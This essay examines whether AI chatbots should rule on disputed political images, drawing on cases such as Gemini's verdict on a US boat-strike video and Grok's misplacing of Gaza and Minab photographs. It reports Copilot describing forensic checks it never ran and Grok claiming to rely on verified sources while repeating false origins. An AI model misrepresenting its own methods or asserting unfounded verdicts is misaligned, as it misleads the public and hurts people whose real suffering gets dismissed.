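# Should AI systems decide whether disputed political images and videos are real?

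## How disputed images are checked and why people ask AI

An authenticity dispute is a public disagreement over whether a photograph, video or recording is genuine and shows what the people sharing it say it shows. The disputes with the highest stakes concern wars, elections and police violence, but a minor one from Thanksgiving 2026 has most of the same elements. On 28 November Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, posted a picture on X with a caption about watching the Michigan–Ohio State football game with his father. Other users checked it on two public websites, one run by Google and one by OpenAI, that look for the hidden marks AI image tools leave in their output. The sites flagged it. Users then added a Community Note, a correction that X displays under a post, describing the picture as AI-generated, "as confirmed by OpenAI's official verification tool." Khanna answered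 that he had used AI only to blur some framed family photos in the room. He posted another version with plain white boxes over the frames, and the tools flagged nothing in it.

Novak (2026), in *Don't Be Like Ro Khanna*, sided with the congressman, writing that the photo was real and that a chatbot may put its invisible mark on an entire image after even a trivial edit. Khanna's account was sloppy. In an earlier reply, quoted by Marsden (2026) in *Ro Khanna Admits Using AI on Football Photo After Community Note*, he mentioned one blurred picture, but Novak counted two, plus a third that the AI had removed. Still, this discrepancy gives no reason to think that AI invented the room, the father or the game.

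The Community Note was a verdict, meaning a statement by a person or an AI system that a piece of media is real, fake, altered or miscaptioned. It was roughly right about the image file but wrong about the scene the image showed. Because this was a football photo, the mistake only annoyed a politician for a weekend. The same mistake matters far more when the picture shows a bombed school and the verdict helps or hurts an interested party, meaning a government, politician, company or movement with something to gain or lose.

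### Three questions inside "is this real?"

People who ask whether a picture is real may be asking whether AI made or altered the file (the file question), whether it shows the place and time its caption gives (the caption question), or whether the event happened (the event question). The answers can differ. Suppose a road bridge collapses on a Monday, the transport ministry denies it, and four pictures circulate.

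| Picture | Did AI make or alter the file? | Does it show that bridge on that Monday? | Did the bridge fall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A phone photo from the riverbank | No | Yes | Yes |
| The same photo, after the photographer had a chatbot blur a child's face | Yes, in part | Yes | Yes |
| A photo of another collapse, abroad, eight years earlier | No | No | Yes |
| An image that someone generated to illustrate the news | Yes | No | Yes |

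The ministry could truthfully say that the generated image is fake and leave the public believing that the bridge still stands. Conversely, if the bridge had never fallen, someone could use the old photo from abroad to claim that it had, and the photo would still pass any accurate test for AI.

A disputed video can be falsely described without any use of AI, or it can be only partly AI-generated. During the US-Israeli war on Iran in 2026, X users shared a real video of a huge explosion as footage of the fighting. Tuquero (2026), in *Social media feeds are awash with Iran war misinformation*, traced it to a 2015 explosion at a chemical warehouse in Tianjin, China. EBU's *AI on the frontlines*, a round-up of checks by European public broadcasters, describes a clip from the official account of Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, that combined genuine footage of him with an AI-generated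 voice addressing Iranians in Farsi.

### How a person checks a picture

Human verifiers mostly work on provenance, which means finding out who made a picture or recording, when and where they made it, and what has been done to it since. First Draft's *Verification as a process* sets out five checks that Claire Wardle, then director of Eyewitness Media Hub, taught to journalists. They cover whether the file is the original, who the source is, and when, where and why that person captured it. Wardle cautioned that no single tool is perfect and that their strength comes from combining them.

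The verifier first saves the file, because posts disappear and platforms compress images and videos and strip out their metadata, the record of time, device and sometimes location that a camera stores with a picture. Alex Mahadevan, in a 2026 guide that the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN) republished, therefore advises downloading the original and avoiding screen recordings. Malachy Browne, who runs visual investigations at the New York Times, says in CJR's *The Future of Visual Investigations, If We Can't Trust Our Eyes* that copies of a video can have altered frame rates, which may cause an analyst to miss a detonation.

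The next step is a reverse image search. Tools such as Google's or TinEye turn the colours, shapes and textures of a picture into a digital fingerprint and look for matches in a database; for a video, the verifier uploads a still. In an example from Tuquero, a photo on X supposedly showed the Lebanese army and Hezbollah capturing towns in northern Israel, but the search led to a Reuters picture from May 2023 of Hezbollah members on a military exercise. An empty result doesn't show that footage is new or real. ABC News, describing its own verification work on the war in Ukraine, warned that these searches almost always return nothing for breaking-news video.

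The search also helps find the earliest copy. WITNESS, an organisation that works with video evidence of human rights abuses, recommends sorting results by date and repeating the same keywords on several platforms. If a copy predates the event, the caption is wrong. A copy from the right day proves little by itself, but it may lead to the person who first uploaded the picture, whose other posts the verifier can then read. A photo checklist from First Draft (2017) counts an anonymous email, or a username that appears nowhere else online, as a weak source. Under the same checklist, a picture may be a composite if a search returns similar pictures with some identical features.

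If the picture may be new, the verifier tries to work out where and when it was taken. Geolocation means matching visible details, such as a shopfront, a road marking or a roofline, against street-level and satellite images. Older satellite images help test the date, and the angle of shadows gives a rough time of day. After a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, at the start of the war, journalists from several European broadcasters located the site this way. According to the EBU, satellite images showed the school near two Revolutionary Guard buildings with identifying signs in Farsi, and eyewitness videos further confirmed the area.

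Other footage of the same moment is often the best test, since a forger would have to fake every angle consistently. After federal officers killed Renee Good and Alex Pretti in Minneapolis, the Minnesota Star Tribune synchronized bystanders' clips using the spikes that gunshots left in the audio, and the result contradicted what members of the Trump administration had said. The newspaper also wanted to report that the officer who shot Good had left the scene, but it withheld that claim because its team lost sight of him for a few frames between clips. A lack of other footage can also be evidence. Posts in March 2026 claimed that Iran had sunk the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln, an event that many people nearby would have seen and perhaps filmed. PolitiFact found no credible report of it, and the markings on the ship in the video did not match photographs of the real carrier.

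Finally, the verifier talks to whoever took the picture. On 7 July 2005, while news organisations were still reporting a power surge on the London Underground, the BBC received a photograph from Alexander Chadwick that was one of the first to show there had been a bombing. *Verifying Images*, a chapter of the *Verification Handbook*, recounts that staff examined the photograph closely and contacted him to ask what he had seen before they broadcast it.

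These checks can fail. After the explosion at Al-Ahli Arab Hospital in Gaza City in October 2023, several expert teams studied the same videos and published contradictory findings, and corrections followed. The dispute was about who had caused the explosion, not whether it had happened, and even a perfectly authenticated video may not show who was responsible. Footage has also become scarcer. Alison Killing of the Financial Times told CJR that far less had come out of Gaza and Iran than out of Syria or Ukraine, which leaves less to cross-check. Henk van Ess, who builds verification tools, thinks the hardest fakes to detect are photos that are 99 per cent real, where someone has changed only a detail such as the badge on a soldier's uniform.

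### What a detector, a watermark reader and a chatbot return

An AI detector is a program trained to estimate how likely it is that AI generated or altered a file. It needs only the picture, with no hidden mark, and its score does not show whether the caption is accurate or the event happened. Detectors can label a genuine file as AI-generated, which is a false positive, or label an AI-generated file as genuine. *That's Not Natalie Harp With President Trump. But Is It AI?* (Novak, 2026) describes a case of the second kind, involving viral images that appeared to show President Trump kissing an aide on a golf course. The detector ZeroGPT rated them "93% real", and a second detector agreed with high confidence, but a watermark reader then found OpenAI's mark in them. A figure like 93 per cent is the program's own output, not a measured success rate, so a user cannot tell from it how often the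 program is right about such pictures.

A watermark reader makes a narrower check, looking for a hidden signal that an AI generator puts in its output so that a matching tool can recognise it. Google's watermark is called SynthID, and OpenAI adopted it for images in May 2026. Many of these tools also look for content credentials, which are signed records attached to a file that state its origin and edits. A positive reading is strong evidence that the file passed through a particular company's tools, but no evidence that the scene is invented. OpenAI's checking page says only that the tool looks for signs that its products "processed" a file, and the company's help page adds that a positive result does not confirm that the content is accurate or in the right context. A negative reading is weaker evidence, because the image may come from another company's generator or the mark may not have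 survived editing. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) says that the tool will draw no definite conclusion in such cases. Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* notes that a very small edit may carry no detectable mark. Khanna's unflagged second version is therefore consistent with his story but does not prove it. Novak, writing about the golf pictures the day after the Khanna article, did not rest the case on the watermark either, and pointed out that no reliable source had anything to support the scene.

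General chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and X's Grok, will answer all three questions at once in fluent prose. This accounts for much of their appeal and many of the problems with using them. CJR's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (2025) reports a test in which the Tow Center at Columbia University gave seven chatbots ten press photographs. Only 14 of 280 answers had the place, date and photographer all correct. Most of the models seemed to put the picture into words, search the web for those words, and refine the search. With a photo of the 2024 floods in Valencia, Perplexity used a Spanish number plate, the stonework and the muddy brown water to identify the right place, date and photographer. Grok picked up many of the same clues but gave too much weight to a shirt that read "Venice Beach" and answered Venice, Italy. Copilot placed a photo of an earthquake in Myanmar at St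 Basil's Cathedral in Moscow and described forensic checks that it had not run, so a chatbot's account of its method is poor evidence that it used the method.

Those models are now old, and GPT-5 did best, partly because it sometimes seemed to run a real reverse image search. In a more recent trial, staff at Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, put neutral questions to Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models just before publishing each fact-check. They counted 39 major errors in five months, starting in February. Google objected that the trial used out-of-date models through a developer channel, and said its own retest on the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the claims. OpenAI objected that Full Fact had supplied links to social media posts instead of the images themselves. Both are fair complaints about the error count. However, Google ran its retest after Full Fact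 had contacted it, when fact-checks on these claims were already online. Full Fact had seen several chatbots switch to the right answer by citing its articles, so the retest cannot show what Gemini would have said before those fact-checks were published.

A chatbot's verdict is often second-hand evidence, about as reliable as the pages the chatbot found, and it is weakest in the first hours, when there are few pages to find. The Gemini app can also read SynthID watermarks, so a user who asks it about a picture may get a watermark reading or only the model's impression, and needs to know which. In November 2025, RNZ (2025) carried an AFP report that Gemini had called a protest picture genuine although Google's own AI had produced it.

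### The liar's dividend, and the pull of a quick answer

Fakes do damage when people believe them, but they also help anyone who wants people to disbelieve something true. In *Deep Fakes*, the law professors Chesney and Citron (2019) gave the name "liar's dividend" to the benefit a person gains by calling genuine evidence fake. They argue that this benefit grows as convincing fakes become common, and also with every successful campaign to teach the public about them, because people who have learned to doubt video will doubt authentic video as well. Poynter, the American journalism institute, reports that politicians and even police have learned to dismiss real photos and videos in this way.

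Governments can also cause people to doubt the images they release. The Star Tribune's Jake Steinberg recalled that the Department of Homeland Security had used AI to make a woman under arrest appear to be crying. When the government released a photo of the gun it said officers had recovered from Pretti, people immediately asked whether it was real. Imogen Piper of the Washington Post now worries more about convincing people that something is real than about showing that something is synthetic. Content credentials from cameras may help in time, since some manufacturers are adopting the standard, but a bystander's clip will often have lost them after passing through several apps.

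AI tools strengthen the liar's dividend in a way that Chesney and Citron did not discuss. In 2019, a politician who called a video fake had mainly his own word to offer. Now he can cite a detector score or a chatbot's reply, which looks like an impartial third party's finding.

The public has several reasons to ask these tools too. Careful verification is slow, while a chatbot answers in seconds. Eliot Higgins of Bellingcat, an investigative group that works from public sources, says his team would normally wait 24 hours to get an article out, but moved faster in Minneapolis to get ahead of official statements. Professional work has also become expensive. Manisha Ganguly of the Guardian says that she began with a laptop and a phone and that the job now needs costly software. A chatbot is often free and, on X, is available in the replies under the disputed post. People who think newspapers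 take sides may also prefer a machine that seems neutral, whether or not it is. And platforms use fewer professional fact-checkers. Meta ended its partnerships with them in the United States in 2025 and turned to notes written by users, the system X already had. Those notes can also depend on AI, as they did when the volunteers who wrote the one under Khanna's photo left the question to an AI company's tool.

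AI can still help people check pictures. Foeke Postma, a Bellingcat researcher, uses chatbots to point out vegetation, building styles and signs that he might not notice himself, and CJR found that most of the models in its test could read out-of-focus text that helped to place a street scene in Los Angeles. In such work the AI assists, because it gives a lead that a person can check by other means. It would be ruling if people treated the same output as final. Lead Stories' *FAKE Photo Showing Donald Trump Walking With JFK Jr. Is AI-Generated* (2026) cites two detectors that scored the picture as at least 99 per cent likely to contain AI-generated content, and it also cites the original photograph, published in June 2025, in which Trump is alone. That photograph supports the verdict even without the detectors, whereas the note about Khanna had no evidence besides the result from OpenAI's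 tool.

The usual advice is to treat a chatbot's answer as a clue and verify it. This is hardest for the people who turned to the chatbot because they could not do the checking themselves. Mike Caulfield, a researcher on online information, told CJR that without some expertise a user cannot tell when the model is doing well and when it is making things up. A trained verifier with both answers about the Valencia flood would have followed up the number plate and disregarded the T-shirt, but most people see only one answer, which might be the one about Venice.

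## A Venezuelan minister cites Gemini against a US strike video

On Tuesday 2 September 2025 President Trump told reporters that US forces had just hit a boat carrying drugs out of Venezuela. He then posted a video on his platform, Truth Social. The silent overhead footage shows a speedboat crossing open water, an explosion, and the boat on fire. Trump wrote that the strike had killed 11 members of Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang that Washington lists as a terrorist organisation. Stewart, Ali and Holland (2025) reported for Reuters that the strike was the first known operation since Trump had sent warships to the southern Caribbean, and that people in Caracas worried that the real target was their own government.

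Freddy Ñáñez, Venezuela's communications minister, replied the same day. He wrote on Telegram, as quoted by the Spanish news agency EFE, that Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, seemed to be still lying to his president and had now given him an AI video as "proof". Gizmodo's *Venezuela Claims Trump's Video of Strike Against Suspected Drug Smugglers Is AI* translated the version on X, where he added "(thus proven)". As proof, he published the text of an answer from Gemini, Google's chatbot.

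The Trinidad and Tobago Guardian printed that text at length in English. Gemini's response described the video as most likely AI-made. It compared the explosion to "a simplified, almost cartoonish animation", called the water "highly stylised and unnatural", and cited motion artifacts and a lack of realistic detail. It also listed the word "UNCLASSIFIED" on the screen and a watermark of unknown origin as elements common in AI-generated content. Its only qualifications were the words "most likely" and a statement that it could not confirm with certainty which tools someone had used, which assumes that someone had used one.

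Gemini had addressed only whether the video was authentic. Ñáñez used its answer to accuse Rubio of lying, and other officials went further. Crónica Uno (2025), a Venezuelan news site, reported that the governing party was claiming the strike itself was made up.

### What other people found

Reuters ran the video through a manipulation detection tool on the first day and found no evidence of manipulation. It did not name the tool, described its checks as initial and said it would keep reviewing the footage. This caution was sensible because a detector can miss a fake. When Trump posted a video of another strike later that month, Reuters found it partly blurred and could not confirm whether it had been manipulated. According to mitú's *Everything We Know About the U.S. Strike on an Alleged Drug Boat*, the Associated Press (AP) noted that the black-and-white footage of 2 September was too unclear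 to show 11 people or any drugs. Even proof that the video was real would therefore have left most of Trump's caption unproven.

The better evidence came from San Juan de Unare, a fishing village in the state of Sucre. Relatives and neighbours there told reporters from El Pitazo, an independent Venezuelan outlet, that 11 men had died on their way to Trinidad and Tobago. Families posted names, photographs and tributes on social media, and the newspaper El Nacional (2025) contrasted these with the government's claim. El Pitazo's director, César Batiz, said the boat had left on the night of 1 September with eight men from the village and three from nearby communities. He said it was 12 metres long and had four engines. The boat in Trump's clip also has four engines, although Batiz could have taken that detail from the clip.

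The testimony is better evidence that the event happened than of who the 11 men were. Associated Press (AP) reporter Garcia Cano went to the area within days to identify them, but told an editor, Wilber, that people had been too afraid to speak and the trip had produced no solid names. Several fishermen and a local leader did tell AP that the boat had set out from San Juan de Unare. They asked for anonymity, fearing retaliation from President Nicolás Maduro's government, which had an interest in their silence. By May 2026, according to The Guardian's *13 men killed by US military boat strikes identified*, journalists could name only 16 of the 194 people killed in the whole strike campaign.

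Then the government changed its account. Diosdado Cabello, the interior minister, had at first told state television that the footage appeared to be AI-generated and that Washington was using it to manipulate public opinion. On Thursday of the following week he said there, "They openly confessed to killing 11 people." Baird Maritime's *Venezuelan minister alleges*, which carries the Reuters text, also quotes him calling the strike a murder and mentioning families who wanted their missing relatives. Ñáñez had offered the supposedly fake video as proof that Rubio was lying. That argument was very weak once Cabello had accepted the deaths, though the video could still have been fake even if the strike happened.

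Cabello also insisted that none of the dead were drug traffickers. In the Associated Press article *Trump accused boat crews of being narco-terrorists*, published that November, villagers contradicted both governments, saying that the men killed in the strikes had been running drugs but were not narco-terrorists.

In December 2025 a small group of American lawmakers watched the unedited recording in closed briefings. The Intercept's *Video of U.S. Military Killing Boat Strike Survivors Is Horrifying, Lawmakers Reveal* (2025) explained that Trump had posted an edited clip, which shows the first strike but leaves out a second one that killed two survivors at the wreck. Two people familiar with the recording told CBS News that the survivors had been waving before the second strike. The Intercept (2026) wrote that public anger had forced the Pentagon to admit that the survivors were shipwrecked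 when it killed them.

The video was therefore genuine but seriously misleading because of what it left out. Nothing in Gemini's answer indicated this. People who spent September arguing about whether the water looked natural were examining the video's authenticity, when the problem was the omission.

### Why the published answer was weak evidence

Readers had little more than the minister's text. He did not give the full prompt, so they could not tell whether he had asked Gemini a neutral question or asked it to list signs of fakery. NewsNation's *Venezuelan official questions validity of recent US strike, citing AI* says only that he "allegedly" had the conversation. It was also unclear which words were his and which were the chatbot's. Gizmodo's list of Gemini's reasons ends with an appeal to Rubio to stop encouraging war, but EFE attributes that appeal to Ñáñez.

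The quality of the file Ñáñez gave Gemini is also unknown. He shared Trump's video on his own Telegram channel, and one or more platforms may have compressed the copy before Gemini analyzed it. Compression smooths water and smoke, and black-and-white footage shot from far overhead already has little fine detail. A poor copy of a genuine military recording would probably have the qualities that Gemini described as artificial.

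Gemini also counted the word "UNCLASSIFIED" on the video as evidence of AI generation, which is a worse error. The US government puts that word on footage it is free to release, and it appeared again on the video of the later strike. A person who knew this would have counted the marking as slight evidence for an official source, or as no evidence, since a forger could add it too.

In the published text, Gemini gave no reasons based on the video's provenance. It cited no earlier copy, location or witness. The Department of Defense had posted the video on X, so its origin was not in doubt. The useful questions were whether the department had fabricated it and whether independent evidence confirmed the strike. The text also doesn't mention a SynthID reading, although Gemini did mention one the following January when PolitiFact asked it about a fake picture of Maduro's capture.

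Users on X asked Grok the same question, and one reply that Gizmodo quoted pointed to "stylized explosions and unnatural water effects". Grok also cited the Venezuelan officials' claim, so it may have picked up the minister's reasons rather than reached the same conclusion as Gemini independently. The reply ended in uncertainty, partly because it wrongly said the Department of Defense had released no footage.

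Finally, Ñáñez, who chose to publish the answer, was an interested party. There is no evidence that he asked more than once or suppressed an answer he disliked, but readers could not rule it out, and that possibility alone makes the answer much weaker evidence. Some invented numbers show why. Suppose that a chatbot labels 80 per cent of fake videos and 20 per cent of genuine ones as fake, and that a viewer initially thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a certain video is fake. If an official commits in advance to asking once and publishing the answer, whatever it is, an answer of "fake" is four times as likely for a fake video as for a genuine one, and the viewer should raise the estimate to about 31 per cent.

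Suppose the official can ask ten times and publish only the answer that suits them best. The chance of getting at least one "fake" is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent, if the video is genuine, and nearly 100 per cent if it is fake. The published answer should therefore raise the viewer's estimate that the video is fake only from 10 per cent to 11. Real answers are less independent than this calculation assumes, since a chatbot may repeat the same mistake every time, but an official can also reword the question, upload a worse copy or try another company's chatbot. A government that wanted its AI citation to count as evidence would have to publish the prompt, the file and every answer it received, and even these would show only what the chatbot said.

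### A denial without a chatbot

On the day of the boat strike, Trump dismissed a different video as AI. Gizmodo's *Trump Blames AI for Weird Video of Stuff Being Tossed Out* reports that the video appeared on Instagram on 31 August and showed someone dropping a black bag and a long white object from an upper window of the White House. An official told Time that this was "a contractor who was doing regular maintenance while the President was gone." Hours later, Trump told reporters that the video had "got to be fake", saying the windows were sealed and bulletproof and weighed about 600 pounds each.

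Trump then said, in the AP report that Newsday (2025) published, "If something happens that's really bad, maybe I'll have to just blame AI." He may have been joking, but the remark is a fair description of the liar's dividend. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, examined the video and found no watermark. The shadows, including the falling bag's, were physically consistent, and the flags moved without the usual signs of AI generation. His analysis agrees with the official's statement, and the only contrary evidence Trump offered was his knowledge of the windows. The White House did not answer AP's question about the contradiction.

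The term "liar's dividend" fits Ñáñez less well than Trump. Trump was disowning footage of his own household that had drawn jokes about security, while Ñáñez was disputing footage that his opponent had published with pride. The word "liar" may also be unfair to Ñáñez, since he may have believed Gemini's answer. Researchers have measured how much a politician can gain from such a denial.

### Do politicians gain by calling true stories fake?

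The main evidence comes from *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024), which reports five survey experiments conducted with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had said something insensitive or embarrassing. Most participants read about the scandal, while 3,467 watched a video of it. In four of the experiments, some participants then saw no response from the politician, while others saw one, written by the researchers, that falsely dismissed the story as misinformation.

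One type of statement appealed to uncertainty, claiming that there is so much false material that nobody can know what is true. The other blamed political opponents, to rally the politician's supporters. Participants then rated how far they would support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician, and the researchers combined the ratings into one score. The table shows the changes in that score compared with silence in the two studies that used both text and video. The unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers vary; political psychologists usually call 0.1 a small effect and 0.2 a medium one.

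| Politician's statement | Text, 2021 | Text, 2022 | Video, 2021 | Video, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals to uncertainty | +0.19 | +0.24 | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Blames opponents | +0.15 | +0.21 | No significant effect | +0.14 |

In the 2021 study, 44 per cent of those who read about the scandal and saw no response opposed supporting the politician. Among those who saw one of the two false statements, the figure was between 32 and 34 per cent. That is a large drop for a single statement, and some of it came from voters of the other party.

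The lie mostly failed against video, and the researchers suggest that people find video harder to dismiss. They also say the comparison was flawed because the politician in the video condition had to claim that someone had made a deepfake, whereas the politician in the text condition only had to make the smaller claim that the story was untrue. The lie worked against video only once, just after the 2022 elections, when partisan feeling may have been stronger and more participants had heard of deepfakes. With only two studies, nobody can tell which of these mattered, or whether the result was chance.

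It is less clear whether the lies worked by changing what people believed. In the last study, which asked about this most directly, when the politician stayed silent, 44 per cent of participants believed that he had really made the remark. After a false claim of misinformation, 35 or 36 per cent did. Earlier studies with vaguer questions found no significant change in belief compared with silence. The lies may have worked simply because some people like a politician who fights back.

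A later experiment found a liar's dividend for video as well. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, showed people in Germany a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians slurring through a speech. Participants then read either an apology or a false claim that the clip was a deepfake. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, the politicians scored 4.39 and 4.07 after the false claim, and 2.97 and 3.01 after the apology. Participants who read the false claim were also more inclined to think that someone had manipulated the clip.

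The differences are large, but they do not overturn the earlier result, because Schiff and colleagues compared lying about a video with silence, while Grohmann and colleagues compared it with apologising. A politician who apologises for being drunk at work confirms that it happened, which may lower his ratings. The second experiment had no silent politician, so it cannot show how much the lie helped and how much the apology hurt. The researchers attributed only about a sixth of the gap to people's belief that the clip was fake. The sample was also only 182 people, mostly students, who did not know the politicians and could not vote for them. Still, the experiment suggests that video protects against false denials less well than the American studies implied, at least when viewers have no other information.

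### What an AI citation adds to a bare denial

Neither team tested a politician who cites a chatbot. The closest comparison is in the third American study, where 2,996 people read about a scandal and then saw an apology, a plain denial or a denial that appealed to misinformation. The appeal to misinformation did better than the apology by 0.10 standard deviations. It did better than the plain denial by only 0.06, which could be chance, so on this evidence appealing to misinformation adds little to a plain denial.

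A chatbot's answer might add more than the general claim that "anything can be faked", since it is about the particular video. A doubtful viewer who reads that "the water looks stylised" can check the water, which may well look odd in a compressed clip. Gemini was also an especially useful third party for Caracas because an American company makes it, so nobody could dismiss it as a Venezuelan source. Its answer also gave news outlets more to print than a one-sentence denial, and several of them reproduced the minister's list of visual flaws, mostly with some scepticism. These effects are plausible, but no experiment has yet measured them.

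*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the liar's dividend as the probability that a reasonable viewer still gives to a genuine recording being fake, when the recording has no content credentials but a detector has passed it. That remaining doubt lets a politician deny the recording. The minister's citation should have added almost nothing to it, for the reasons already given about selective publication. In practice, the citation would add more doubt for viewers who took it as an impartial test, and most for those who already wanted a reason to disbelieve Washington. The text also argues that voters mostly do not fall for fakes, and that the harm lies in giving people an excuse to disbelieve what is genuine.

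It argues that once most authentic recordings carry such credentials, the liar's dividend, or the benefit of dismissing real footage as fake, falls to zero for signed recordings. That would help a bystander whose footage a government calls fake, if the credentials survived sharing. Credentials would have helped less in September 2025, because Ñáñez accused the US government itself of producing a fake, and a Pentagon signature would only have confirmed who released the clip. A signed version could have left out the second strike too.

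Correction can work too. In one of the American studies, a fact-check that rejected the politician's false claim wiped out his gain, although the gain in that study was small. Participants read the fact-check straight after the lie, but in Venezuela the correction took days and depended on people in San Juan de Unare who were afraid to give their names.

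## Chatbots misplace photographs from Gaza and Minab

Gemini's answer to Ñáñez was about whether AI had made a video. In July and August 2025, X users asked Grok where and when certain photographs of hungry children in Gaza had been taken, which looks like an easier question. News agencies normally store the place and date with each photograph, along with the photographer's name. Grok still gave the wrong country for at least four such photographs.

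| Photograph | Where and when the photographer took it | Grok's answer |
|---|---|---|
| A girl in a crowd pleading for food, by Abdel Kareem Hana for AP | Gaza City, 26 July 2025 | Iraq, August 2014 |
| Yazan Abu Ful, aged two, and his mother, by Jehad Alshrafi for AP | Shati refugee camp, Gaza City, 23 July 2025 | Yemen, 2016 |
| A starving child, by Omar al-Qattaa for AFP | Gaza, July 2025 | Yemen, 2016 |
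| Mariam Dawwas, aged nine, and her mother, by Omar al-Qattaa for AFP | Gaza City, 2 August 2025 | Yemen, October 2018 |

Israel's government was an interested party. Netanyahu had said there was no starvation in Gaza, while the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification, an international system for grading hunger crises, warned that the worst-case scenario of famine was unfolding there.

### Four photographs from Gaza

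A post on X on 27 July described Hana's picture of the girl correctly and drew more than five million views. Users asked Grok about the picture. *Fact check* (2025), by the German broadcaster DW, quotes a reply that it showed a girl from the Yazidi minority fleeing ISIS on a truck near Sinjar mountain on 10 August 2014. Dirga (2025), in *Grok gets it completely wrong with claims about Gaza girl photo*, found another reply that gave the date as 11 August and credited a Reuters photographer, Rodi Said. A Facebook post that tagged Grok gave the date as 13 August and the place as a border crossing. A person who saw only one of these versions had no way to notice that the dates conflicted.

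DW's reverse image search led to AP, which had a set of 11 photographs of people struggling to get donated food at a community kitchen. Another AP picture shows the same girl from a different angle. This is much better evidence than a caption alone. An agency could mislabel one picture, but it would be hard to explain a whole sequence from Gaza City in July 2025 if the girl had been photographed in Iraq eleven years earlier.

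Grok's answers remained inconsistent after other users objected. At 2.59 am on 28 July, it posted a correction that named Hana, gave the right date and said no 2014 match existed. About thirty hours later, it described the Yazidi story as confirmed in another reply.

Senator Bernie Sanders posted two pictures of Yazan Abu Ful to rebut Netanyahu. When a user asked what year they were from, Grok answered 2016 and named a hospital in Hodeida, Yemen. Other users then filled the replies to Sanders's post with this answer, and Grok repeated it in French. *False claims about Gaza photos based on mistake by Elon Musk's chatbot* (Atkinson, 2025) traced the pictures to AP's library, whose entry lists the photographer, the date and the refugee camp.

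Grok's errors about AFP's photographs led to accusations against a politician and a newspaper in France. *Grok, is that Gaza?* (Orsini and Mahieddine, 2025) reports that Aymeric Caron, a left-wing, pro-Palestinian member of parliament, posted the picture of Mariam Dawwas. Grok identified her as Amal Hussain, a seven-year-old Yemeni girl, and Caron's critics accused him of spreading disinformation. The newspaper Libération had already been accused of manipulation over al-Qattaa's July photograph, for the same reason. AFP could check the picture of Mariam directly because its own photographer had taken it and its reporters could talk to her mother, Modallala. She told them that Mariam had weighed 25 kilograms before the war and now weighed nine.

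When a user challenged Grok about Mariam's picture, it replied, "I do not spread fake news; I base my answers on verified sources." It later acknowledged the mistake, but the next day it again said the picture was from Yemen. AFP also tried Le Chat, the chatbot of the French company Mistral, which gave the same wrong location. Mistral trains Le Chat partly on AFP's articles under an agreement with the agency. A model can learn about events from the words in articles, but this training doesn't give it a way to look up a photograph from that week.

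If Grok had been right about Caron's picture, Caron would have owed his followers a correction, but people in Gaza would have been just as hungry. DW found that many users took the supposed mislabelling as evidence that the hunger was less severe than people there reported. A correctly captioned photograph doesn't prove a famine either. Yazan reportedly has a genetic disease as well as malnutrition, and no picture of one child can show how many others are starving. The World Health Organization provides better evidence of the scale, having reported 74 deaths from malnutrition in Gaza in 2025, 63 of them in July.

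### The graves at Minab

The failure recurred in March 2026, after the strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab. European broadcasters had located the school from satellite images. Iranian authorities reported around 170 dead, most of them children. Days later, Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small, newly dug graves. Some opposition accounts run by Iranians abroad immediately labelled it AI-generated, according to *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026).

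According to the AI Incident Database's *Minab Hermud Cemetery*, Gemini and Grok treated the picture as a real photograph of some other disaster, in Turkey or Indonesia. These locations contradict each other, and both contradict the claim that AI generated the picture. Yet each account gave readers the same reason to dismiss the minister's post.

Researchers confirmed the location with satellite images and other visual evidence. Fresh graves change the ground over a wide area, so an analyst can compare the rows and their surroundings in a photograph with satellite images, and earlier images help to establish when the digging began. Neither method relies on the word of the foreign minister, who had an interest in being believed.

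Grok was also wrong about a genuine picture of the destruction at the school. Social media users linked the picture to a 2021 attack in Kabul and accused the Spanish broadcaster RTVE and other outlets of publishing a fake. For hours, Grok's replies supported the accusers and called the media reports a hoax. RTVE's checkers complained in the EBU round-up that Grok had accepted posts from disinformation accounts that offered no evidence.

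Some images of Minab were indeed fake, which made these accusations easier to believe. One widely shared image showed people leaning over children's body bags, and Zarah Sultana, a British MP, was among those who posted it. Siwei Lyu, a digital forensics expert at the University at Buffalo, told Full Fact that AI had generated it. Several shrouds carried the same portrait, other portraits were featureless smears, and people in the background merged into each other. The earliest account Full Fact could find posting the image had admitted sharing an AI-generated picture "symbolically". Like the generated picture of the fallen bridge in the opening example, the image used an invented scene to depict real deaths.

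*Fact check* (2026), from the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, reached the same verdict on a picture of the girls' funeral, possibly not the same picture, after finding two identical photo frames in it. The Iranian embassy in Austria also published a fake image of a bloodstained schoolbag, in which Google's detector found the company's own watermark. People had good reason to be wary of pictures from Iranian officials, so the graves photograph needed a check that did not rely on its source. This is also why a chatbot did so much harm by inventing an origin for the photograph.

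Alimardani and Rigot point out that the Iranian state has long dismissed evidence of its own violence as foreign fabrication, and that this time the same accusation was made about a picture the state had published. They argue that a false claim can succeed even if it fails verification, as long as it creates "an interval of doubt". The parents in Minab had to spend that interval proving that their children were dead. The argument about the harm to the families is convincing, but the article doesn't measure how many people changed their minds, or for how long.

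### Trump on the missile fragments

President Trump, whose forces were under suspicion, later raised the possibility of AI fakery too. Senate Democrats' *TRANSCRIPT* (2026) gives the full text of his 14 July interview with Trey Yingst of Fox News. Yingst mentioned images of fragments at the site that appeared to come from American Tomahawk missiles, and asked whether old intelligence or a mistake could have led to the strike. Trump agreed that it could, then said it was "also possible that those images that you have are AI generated", because the Iranians were very good at making such things.

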